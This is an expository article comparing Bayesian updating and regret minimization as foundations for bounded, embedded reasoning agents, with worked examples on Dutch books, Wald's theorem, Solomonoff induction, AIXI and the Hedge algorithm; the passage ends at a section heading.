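# Regret minimization and Bayesian updating as foundations for bounded reasoning agents

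## Two standards for judging a reasoner with limited means

Bayesian updating and regret minimization are two accounts of good reasoning under uncertainty. A Bayesian reasoner starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses about the world and revises them by the rules of probability as observations come in. Under regret minimization, a reasoner does well if, over a long run of predictions or decisions, it never falls far behind the best strategy in a fixed set, whatever happens. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use both accounts, and researchers who study artificial agents have treated each as a possible theory of what those agents should believe and do.

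Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea of regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Savage measured an action by how far it falls short of the best action available in the same circumstances. He called this shortfall "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion"; the name probably comes from the mathematician John Milnor. Savage also supplied the best-known axioms for the Bayesian account, so the two ideas did not start out in rival schools. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) credits David Blackwell, James Hannan and others with the first work on regret over long sequences of predictions, also in the 1950s. Computer scientists took up the subject around 1990 as a model of machine learning.

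### A forecaster with a daily score

Suppose a forecaster must announce, every evening, a probability $p_t$ that it will rain on the next day, day $t$. The next day it either rains or stays dry; call the outcome $y_t$. A loss function turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

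$$\ell(p_t, y_t) = -\ln p_t \ \text{ if it rains}, \qquad \ell(p_t, y_t) = -\ln(1-p_t) \ \text{ if it stays dry.}$$

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of forecasting a 30% chance of rain. The loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.20, if it rains and $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36, if it stays dry. A forecaster who gives rain zero probability suffers an infinite loss if it rains. The losses are added up across days.

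A hypothesis is a rule $h$ that fixes a probability for each outcome, possibly depending on everything observed so far. Let the forecaster have just two. Under the "dry climate" hypothesis the probability of rain is 0.3 every day; under the "wet climate" hypothesis it is 0.6. The prior $\pi(h)$ is the probability the forecaster gives each hypothesis before the first observation, say one half each. The forecast for the first day is then the average of the two rules, weighted by the prior:

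$$p_1 = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(\text{rain}) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.45.$$

It rains. Conditioning, also known as Bayesian updating, replaces each probability by the old conditional probability given the observation:

$$\pi(h \mid y) = \frac{\pi(h)\,h(y)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(y)}.$$

The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next day. Here the probability of the wet climate rises from one half to two thirds, because rain is twice as probable in the wet climate as in the dry one, and the next forecast is 0.50. If the second day is dry, the probability of the wet climate falls to 8/15 and the third forecast is 0.46.

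A regret minimizer may use the same two rules, but in a different role. They are now competitors, and together they form the comparison class, the set of strategies against which the forecaster's performance counts as good or bad. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call the members "experts" and allow them to be almost anything. An expert can be a black box with unknown computing power and private information, or the whole class can be a statistical model in which each expert is the ideal forecaster for one possible state of the world. Cumulative regret after $T$ days is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of the class $\mathcal{E}$:

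$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(e_t, y_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the probability of rain that expert $e$ gives for day $t$. After one wet day and one dry day, the forecaster above has lost 1.49. The constant forecast of 0.6 has lost 1.43 and the constant forecast of 0.3 has lost 1.56. The regret is about 0.06. Nobody could have known on the first evening which expert would turn out best; the formula picks the winner in hindsight.

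Regret subtracts the loss of the best rule in a class because, as Foster and Rakhlin explain, no useful guarantee about total loss is possible without some assumption about where the outcomes come from, since some sequences are hard for every reasoner. It is still possible to guarantee a loss close to that of the best rule in the class, but the value of this guarantee depends on the class. Matching two crude rules means little if a third rule, outside the class, would have predicted every day correctly.

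### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use the word "regret" for at least three different things, and results about one of them need not hold for the others.

Cumulative regret, as defined above, depends on the particular sequence of wet and dry days. A worst-case regret bound is a number $B(T)$ that $R_T$ cannot exceed on any sequence whatever:

$$R_T(y_1, \dots, y_T) \le B(T) \quad \text{for every } y_1, \dots, y_T.$$

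Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the usual target, which is for regret per day, $R_T/T$, to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. This must hold uniformly over all sequences, including those that an adversary picks after studying the forecaster's method. The forecaster may go on losing, but in the long run it loses no more per day than the best expert.

Bayesian regret brings a prior back in. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over possible environments $M$, each of which generates outcomes by its own chance process. Foster and Rakhlin define the Bayesian regret as the average of the regret over both sources of chance:

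$$\mathrm{BR}_T(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}^{M}[R_T].$$

In problems where the learner acts, the benchmark inside $R_T$ is usually the best action for the given environment. Bayesian regret averages over the prior, so it can be small even when regret is large in some environments. For example, a learner with regret 1 in environments with a combined prior probability of 99%, and regret 500 in the remaining 1%, has a Bayesian regret of about 6 and a worst-case regret of 500.

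Savage defined regret for a single decision, with no sequence and no learning. Suppose the forecaster's village must decide once whether to hold its fair outdoors or indoors, with the following payoffs.

| | Payoff if dry | Payoff if rain | Regret if dry | Regret if rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Indoors | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In each state of the world, the regret of an option is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of the option. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, write this for an act $f$ from a menu $\mathcal{A}$ of available acts, in state $s$ and with utility $u$, as

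$$\mathrm{reg}_{\mathcal{A}}(f, s) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{A}} u(g(s)) - u(f(s)).$$

The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose largest regret over all states is smallest. Here that is the outdoor fair, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 5 for the indoor fair. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, discusses this rule alongside two others for how doctors should choose treatments. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum payoff, which here is the indoor fair, with a minimum of 4 rather than 2. A Bayesian maximizes expected payoff, and so chooses the outdoor fair whenever the probability of rain is below 5/7, about 71%. Manski describes maximin and minimax regret as two ways for someone without a prior to act acceptably whatever the true state is.

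Under Savage's rule, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option is not chosen. If the village could also hold the fair in a tent, which pays 3 if dry and 8 if it rains, the largest regret would be 6 outdoors, 5 indoors and 7 in the tent. The rule would then switch from the outdoor fair to the indoor one, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

Often an option has uncertain results even within one state. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply Savage's idea to policies, which are complete rules for acting. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$ (here $\pi$ stands for a policy, not a prior), minimax expected regret selects the policy that achieves

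$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \Big].$$

Halpern and Leung state a version for any set of probability distributions over the states, in which the agent chooses the act with the smallest worst-case expected regret across the set. In either version, the agent chooses only once, even if the policy it chooses then takes thousands of actions. Proving that a learner's cumulative regret grows slowly therefore does not prove that it satisfies minimax expected regret, or vice versa.

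### Bounded and embedded agents

The forecaster with two hypotheses needs only a few multiplications a day. Ideal Bayesian theory assumes far more computation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the ideal with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei can hold in his head every game it might be, and he knows exactly what each button would do in each of them. He is unsure only about which game he is in. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, is in the same position. It gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight on shorter programs. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward, but no computer can carry out these calculations.

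A bounded agent cannot compute every consequence of its beliefs. A forecaster might have the correct equations for the atmosphere and perfect readings from this morning, which together may settle whether it rains tomorrow. But if the calculation takes a week, the forecaster still has to give a probability tonight. Classical Bayesian theory does not allow for this because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Without logical omniscience, an agent can be uncertain about consequences it has not yet worked out, which is called logical uncertainty.

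An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Emmy, a character who lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. An exact model of that environment would have to contain an exact model of Emmy, which would already be as big as she is. Her beliefs can also change the facts they are about. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone mapping the route of an unfinished road cannot draw an accurate map, because the builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong.

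The two limits are distinct, though they usually occur together. Demski and Garrabrant note that a small agent might have a short, correct description of its universe, consisting of the physical laws and starting conditions, and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. An agent with unlimited computing time might still never have thought of the right description.

A learning problem is realizable if the agent's prior gives the true environment a positive probability. Statisticians use the term "well-specified", and game theorists say the prior has a "grain of truth". A misspecified prior gives the true environment probability zero. Suppose that in the forecaster's valley it rains on exactly every other day, starting with the first. Neither the dry climate nor the wet climate describes this pattern, but the forecaster can still update on the data. Every pair of days multiplies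 the odds in favour of the wet climate by 8/7. After a hundred days those odds are nearly 800 to 1, and the forecaster gives a chance of rain close to 60% every evening. Its cumulative regret against the two constant forecasts is still below 0.7, out of a total loss of about 72, so regret doesn't reveal the error either. Judged against those two rules, the forecaster meets both standards, even though a forecast of strict alternation would have lost nothing.

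Something like this is normal for an embedded agent, which cannot store an exact model of its world and so can hardly count on having the true model among its hypotheses.

### The question and four points of disagreement

Which standard should define good reasoning for an agent that is both bounded and embedded, and what can we predict about the agent's behavior from that choice? The second question matters to designers because a system trained for high average reward and one trained for low worst-case regret may act alike in training but differently afterwards.

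The two accounts, and the theories that try to combine them, differ on four matters. One, discussed above, is what an agent can still achieve when it cannot represent the world it is in. Another is irreversible mistakes, where a single wrong step leads the agent into a trap, a state from which it can never recover the lost value.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in a new maze, the mouse may still run skilfully to the empty corner. The disagreement is over whether we can use either standard to predict when this will happen.

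The last question is whether an agent keeps its goals and plans as it learns. Halpern and Leung study part of this question, which they call dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best.

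## The case for Bayesian updating

The usual case for Bayesian updating must establish that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, that new evidence should change them by conditioning, and that the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Each claim has its own argument, and a statistical theorem by Wald and several results about long-run learning support the three claims together.

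### Beliefs as betting prices

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 connected degrees of belief with bets. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees the agent a loss. In the simplest example, from Talbott's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008), an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. It buys both tickets for $1.02, and exactly one of them pays $1, so it loses two cents.

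The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each axiom of probability, how to guarantee a loss for an agent whose prices violate it. An agent that prices a certain truth below $1 will sell, for less than $1, a ticket that must pay $1. If an agent prices two incompatible claims at $0.30 each but "one or the other" at $0.50, a bookmaker can sell it the two separate tickets for $0.60 and buy the combined ticket from it for $0.50. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses $0.10. Conversely, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that an agent whose prices obey the axioms cannot suffer a sure loss on any finite set of bets at those prices. De Finetti called such degrees of belief "coherent".

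The argument is weak as practical advice. An agent can decline to bet, or it may meet a careless bookmaker who takes the losing side. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Ramsey mentioned the "cunning bettor" only in passing, and many philosophers treat the sure loss as a symptom of valuing the same thing differently under different descriptions. The agent above values a pair of tickets at $0.60 and a single ticket with identical payouts at $0.50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument does expose a defect of this kind, provided that beliefs are connected to the evaluation of options in the way the argument assumes.

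The entry also gives an example that matters for bounded agents. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain that it is true. This doubt violates the stronger forms of the axioms, which require logical omniscience, but it does not seem irrational.

### Lewis's argument for conditioning

Coherence at each moment does not determine how an agent should revise its beliefs. An agent could have coherent probabilities on Monday and unrelated but coherent ones on Tuesday. David Lewis's Dutch book argument addresses how beliefs should change over time.

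In an example with Talbott's numbers, a forecaster gives a probability of 1/5 to the barometer falling tonight, 1/5 to rain tomorrow and 1/10 to both. The conditional probability of rain given a falling barometer is therefore 1/2, but the forecaster plans to raise the probability of rain to 0.6 if the barometer falls. A bookmaker who knows this plan offers three bets, each at a price the forecaster accepts.

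| Forecaster's bet | Barometer steady | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight: buy for $0.02 a ticket paying $0.10 if the barometer falls | −$0.02 | +$0.08 | +$0.08 |
| Tonight: sell for $0.50 a ticket paying $1 if it rains, with the sale cancelled if the barometer stays steady | $0 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| After a fall only: buy for $0.60 a ticket paying $1 if it rains | – | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
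| Total | −$0.02 | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

If the barometer falls, the forecaster has sold a rain ticket for $0.50 and bought it back for $0.60, a certain loss of $0.10. The small ticket on the barometer pays back that $0.10, but it costs $0.02 in every case. More generally, if the forecaster plans to give $S$ the probability $q$ after learning $T$, the sure loss per dollar staked is

$$P(T)\,\big|\,q - P(S \mid T)\,\big|.$$

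When $q$ is too low instead of too high, the bookmaker reverses the two rain bets. The forecaster avoids the loss only if the planned probability equals the conditional probability. The bookmaker needs to know the forecaster's plan but needs no special knowledge of the weather.

The argument assumes that the agent has a fixed plan and will learn for certain whether $T$ is true; Richard Jeffrey replied that much real learning isn't like this. The method may also prove too much. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that a similar Dutch book exists against anyone who violates the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs they expect to have later. Yet someone who expects to feel sure of driving safely after several drinks should not feel sure of it now. If bets across time can mislead in that case, they can't by themselves show that agents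 should update by conditioning.

A different argument, which *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists beside Lewis's, needs no bookmaker. Before any evidence arrives, let the agent choose a plan that fixes an action $a_e$ for each possible observation $e$. The expected utility of the plan is

$$\sum_e P(e) \sum_s P(s \mid e)\, u(a_e, s).$$

Each inner sum involves a single action, so the best plan makes each one as large as possible. An agent that waits for $e$, conditions on it and then maximizes expected utility also maximizes each sum. The agent therefore cannot expect, by its present probabilities, to do better by revising its beliefs in some other way. This is probably the more persuasive of the two arguments, though it can persuade only someone who already accepts expected utility.

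### Savage's route to expected utility

Savage's axioms are about preferences between acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state of the world. The agent must be able to rank all acts in one consistent order. It must also obey the "sure-thing principle": if it would prefer act $f$ to act $g$ on learning that it will rain, and also on learning that it will stay dry, it should prefer $f$ before it learns either. Savage proved that whenever preferences satisfy these and some more technical axioms, there are a probability distribution $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

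$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

The distribution is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Savage did not have to assume that the agent has numerical degrees of belief, because they follow from the pattern of its choices. The theorem also does not depend on money, so the bus fare is no longer a difficulty. The minimax regret rule does not meet the requirement of a single ranking, because adding the tent to the village's options reversed the order of the outdoor and indoor fairs.

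Ranking all acts is hard for a bounded agent, which has never considered most of them. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a plan for a mathematical theory of agents, treats theorems like Savage's as evidence rather than conclusive proof. It argues that when a few natural assumptions lead to one narrow mathematical object, this should raise our confidence in that object. Kosoy gives more weight to the success of theories that use expected utility, such as control theory and game theory.

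### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald studied statistical procedures, which are rules that turn data into a decision. The risk $R(\theta,\delta)$ of a procedure $\delta$ is its expected loss in world $\theta$. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if nothing dominates it. Here, a procedure is Bayesian if it has the lowest possible average risk under some prior over worlds. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for every non-Bayesian procedure there is a Bayesian one whose risk is no higher in any world.

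The village fair illustrates why. Suppose the village could hold the fair outdoors (with a payoff of 10 if dry and 2 if it rains), indoors (5 and 4), or under an awning (6 and 2.5). Flipping a coin between outdoors and indoors gives average payoffs of 7.5 and 3, which beat the awning in both kinds of weather, although neither option does so alone. The awning is also not the best choice at any probability of rain, since the outdoor fair has the highest expected payoff when that probability is below 5/7 and the indoor fair does when it is above 5/7.

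Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) explain the general geometry in *Bayes with No Shame*. Each procedure is plotted as a point, with one axis for its risk in each world. Because an agent can randomize between procedures, the points fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every admissible point lies on a line (a hyperplane if there are more than two worlds) that has the whole region on one side. The slope of this line determines a weight for each world. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are a prior, and the procedure at that point is optimal for it. For the line joining the outdoor and indoor fairs, the weights are 2/7 for dry weather and 5/7 for rain.

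Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, review the exact conditions linking admissible and Bayesian procedures. With finitely many worlds and finite risks, every admissible procedure is Bayesian for some prior, and every procedure that is Bayesian for a prior with no zeros is admissible. With infinitely many worlds the match is looser, but under further conditions every admissible procedure is at least a limit of Bayesian ones. For example, the sample average, as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve, is Bayesian for no ordinary prior, but it is the limit of Bayesian estimates as the prior widens. Such limits are not always admissible, as Charles Stein showed. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), the link between admissibility and Bayesian optimality is still not fully understood.

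Admissibility excludes some natural methods, such as forecasting rain with the frequency seen so far, $k$ wet days out of $n$. After three dry days this rule gives rain zero probability, so it risks an infinite logarithmic loss. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the Bayesian forecast $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, here 12.5%, has lower risk for every true chance of rain strictly between 0 and 1. But admissibility is a weak requirement. Forecasting 30% every day regardless of the data is also admissible, because it is Bayesian for a prior that is certain of the dry climate.

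The theorem gives even less guidance on how an agent should compute. It concerns only the relation between data and decisions, and a lookup table or a reflex could produce the same decisions from the same data without storing any probabilities. Risk also excludes the computation a method requires, so the procedure that dominates a bounded agent's method may be one the agent cannot run. If we compare only the methods it can run, and random mixtures of them, the same geometry applies in the finite case, so an undominated method has the lowest average risk in that group for some prior. It may achieve this without conditioning on anything.

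### What a Bayesian learner can expect

Two Bayesians may start with very different priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared data will bring them together if they agree well enough on what is possible. Let $P$ and $Q$ be their probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. In mathematical terms, $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. After $n$ shared observations, measure their disagreement by the largest gap over all events $A$, including events about the entire future:

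$$d_n = \sup_A \big|\,P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\big|.$$

Then $d_n$ tends to zero with $Q$-probability 1. This result is called merging of opinions.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.11 for heads and an optimist who starts with 0.89, both watching a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. The gap over all future events closes more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. The theorem doesn't cover this run, because each agent spreads its prior over a continuum and so gives the exact value 0.65 probability zero. A different theorem applies instead.

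*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian reading, Blackwell and Dubins's result is about what one forecaster believes will happen to the two sets of forecasts. It becomes a guarantee about the world if $Q$ is the process that generates the data. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, applies it in this way to a Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses. If the true process is on the list with positive probability, the Bayesian's predictions merge with the true probabilities. The process need not be stable over time, and the observations need not be independent. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity, the condition on what is possible, is essentially necessary for merging.

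Merging alone does not tell us how long learning takes. A bound comes from the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, the average of all hypotheses $\nu$ weighted by their prior probabilities $w_\nu$. For the true process $\mu$ and any data $x$,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(x).$$

Hutter gives a simple argument for the case in which every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence. Let the agent predict whatever the hypotheses with most of the remaining weight predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of that weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the number of mistakes is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$. For processes that involve chance, Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound

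$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(\sqrt{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $a$ ranges over the possible next observations and $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before time $t$. The total error over an infinite future is finite, and halving the prior probability of the truth adds only $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the limit.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computable process on the list of hypotheses. Each process $\nu$ gets weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Every computable process therefore has a positive weight, and simpler ones get more. The bound on total error becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For a sequence generated by a definite program, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the total number of wrong predictions at no more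 than about 1.4 per bit of the program. If a 100-bit program generates the alternating rain that defeated the forecaster with two constant hypotheses, Solomonoff's mixture makes at most about 140 mistakes in total. However, no computer can calculate $K$ or the mixture exactly.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal agent built on this mixture. If $V(\pi;\nu)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, AIXI follows the policy that achieves

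$$\max_\pi \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V(\pi;\nu).$$

Kosoy describes AIXI as combining Bayesian probability for learning from ignorance, the Solomonoff prior as a form of Occam's razor, and expected utility for planning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "formal gold standard" for general intelligence but notes that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, as if nothing that happens there could overwrite its policy.

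### The defence for bounded agents

No real agent can run AIXI, but a Bayesian can reply that exact conditioning is an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Language models are one example. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from the fact that if training were perfect, a predictor trained to minimize average logarithmic loss over many kinds of sequence would make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over those kinds. How often each kind appears in the training data acts as the prior, and no part of the system has to apply Bayes's rule explicitly.

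Training is never perfect, so Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee survives. Suppose the trained predictor's total logarithmic loss, averaged over the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits. Averaged over environments in the same way, its extra squared prediction error is only of order $\eta$. In a single environment $\mu$, however, the total error can be as large as a constant times

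$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and a prior weight of one in a million, the logarithm is about 20 and the other term is 10,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. They take an opening stretch of data that is rare under the mixture but certain in one environment, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. This hardly affects the average, but it ruins a long run of predictions in that environment. Approximate conditioning is therefore good on average but possibly terrible in rare cases, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a guarantee about one particular environment.

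A bounded agent also needs a prior that fits its circumstances, but it doesn't have to invent one from nothing. Evolution may have favoured animals with useful expectations, people learn many more from their culture, and designers can choose training data. Li and Teng's results support choosing training data, because adding data from important but rare environments gives those environments more weight and so lowers the possible error. Kosoy draws a different lesson from evolution. Human ancestors were selected for gathering berries and escaping lions, but their descendants can write code and design rockets, which Kosoy takes as a hint of some guarantee that holds beyond the average over ancestral conditions.

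### Does the prior do all the work?

The standard objection is that a Bayesian's conclusions are only as good as the prior, which the theory does not supply. Giving every possibility equal weight does not solve this, because the result depends on what counts as a possibility. Rathmanner and Hutter consider 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls, with each ball returned after it is drawn. One could assume that every total number of black draws is equally likely, or that every sequence of draws is. After 999 black balls in a row, the first assumption gives a probability of 1000/1001 that the next ball is black. The second still gives 1/2, because under it the agent can never learn anything about the next ball from earlier draws.

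Solomonoff's weights avoid this trap but depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For any complicated string, someone could design a language in which it has a very short program. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a string's shortest programs in two "natural" programming languages differ in length by no more than the size of a short program that translates between the languages. They admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

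The best Bayesian reply is that every method of learning from data favours some patterns over others, and a prior makes the preference explicit. By Wald's theorem, someone who rejects priors but uses an admissible procedure behaves as if they had a prior, at least in the finite case. The bounds on error also limit how much a poor prior can harm a predictor. A hypothesis that starts a thousand times less probable adds about 7 to the limit on total error, as long as its probability is not zero.

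This reply is much weaker for an agent whose actions determine what it observes. Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI is nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows that policy and never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief, even though its prior gives the true environment positive probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that extra exploration can relieve the problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent learns more reliably, but it no longer takes the actions that are best under its own prior.

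## The case for regret minimization

A Bayesian agent with the dogmatic prior can fail badly in an environment it considers possible. Regret minimization offers a guarantee that does not depend on a prior over environments. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a simple algorithm keeps the learner's regret low however the outcomes arise.

### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a learner has $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, and expert $i$ suffers a loss $\ell_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 in round $t$. The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, has three steps.

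1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow expert $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$, equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$, where $\eta > 0$ is a fixed learning rate, and return to step 2.

With $\eta = 0.5$, an expert with a loss of 1 keeps 61% of its weight, while an expert with no loss keeps all of it. If these are the only two experts, the probability of following the better one rises from 50% to 62%. (With the logarithmic loss and $\eta = 1$, the update is the same as conditioning.)

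The learner's expected loss in round $t$ is $\hat\ell_t = \sum_i p_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}$. If the loss function is convex, a learner that can average the experts' advice, such as their forecasts of rain, does not need to randomize, because the loss of the average forecast is never more than the average of the losses.

The proof that regret stays low follows the total weight, $W_t$. An expert with cumulative loss $L_{i,t}$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, and $W_0 = N$. At the end, the total weight is at least the weight of the best expert alone, so

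$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\ge\; -\eta \min_i L_{i,T} - \ln N.$$

The learner's own losses give a limit in the other direction. For a random quantity between 0 and 1, a classical inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding implies that

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \ln \sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}} \;\le\; -\eta\,\hat\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Now add this up over all rounds, with $\hat L_T$ for the learner's total expected loss. The result is that $\ln(W_T/W_0)$ is at most $-\eta \hat L_T + \eta^2 T/8$. Combining the two limits and dividing by $\eta$ gives

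$$\hat L_T - \min_i L_{i,T} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

If the learner loses a lot, the total weight shrinks a lot, which can happen only if even the best expert loses a lot. The regret bound is lowest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$.

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit per round falls below 0.002. Extra experts add little to the limit because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Increasing the number of experts from 1,000 to a million raises the limit for 10,000 rounds only from 186 to 263.

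The best $\eta$ depends on $T$, which the learner may not know in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the learner can instead use $\sqrt{8 \ln N / t}$ in round $t$, but this roughly doubles the limit on regret, to 373 in the example. They also prove a much lower limit for a learner who knows that the best expert's total loss $L^*$ will be small. This limit is $\sqrt{2L^* \ln N} + \ln N$, or about 44 for 1,000 experts if $L^*$ is 100, however many rounds there are.

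### Why the learner has to hedge

Suppose a learner must predict either "rain" or "dry" in each round and loses 1 for each mistake. If it doesn't randomize, an opponent who knows its method can work out every prediction and choose the opposite outcome, so the learner loses $T$ over $T$ rounds. But if one expert always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather, one of them is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least $T/2$. A learner that randomizes can avoid this, because the opponent may know its method and all its past choices but cannot know the result of a future coin flip.

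Weighting the experts' votes is not enough if the learner always follows the majority. Suppose the learner halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong, and the best of 1,000 experts makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for this method is about 2,430 mistakes, while Hedge makes at most 1,186 on average.

Following whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far is also a mistake. Suppose one expert loses ½ in the first round and the other loses nothing, and that afterwards they take turns losing 1, starting with the expert who is ahead. The leader then loses every round from the second onward. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner who follows the leader loses 9,999, although each expert loses only about 5,000. Hedge would lose less than 5,060. Hannan fixed this problem by adding random noise to the experts' totals before picking the leader. With 1,000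 experts and uniformly distributed noise, however, the limit on regret for 10,000 rounds is over 6,300. Better-chosen noise reduces the limit to the same order as Hedge's.

These limits apply to the expected loss, so a learner that randomizes may exceed them by chance. In the example with 1,000 experts, Hedge's actual regret is below 338 with probability at least 99%.

No method can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Suppose a fair coin determines each outcome and every expert guesses at random. Any learner then makes $T/2$ mistakes on average. Each expert also averages $T/2$ mistakes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$. When $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest of $N$ experts beats this average by about $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$, which matches Hedge's limit. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest expert beats the average by about 162, so no method can guarantee a regret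 much below that figure. The regret in this example comes entirely from comparing the learner with an expert chosen in hindsight, not from any fault in how it learns.

### Calibrated forecasts of any sequence

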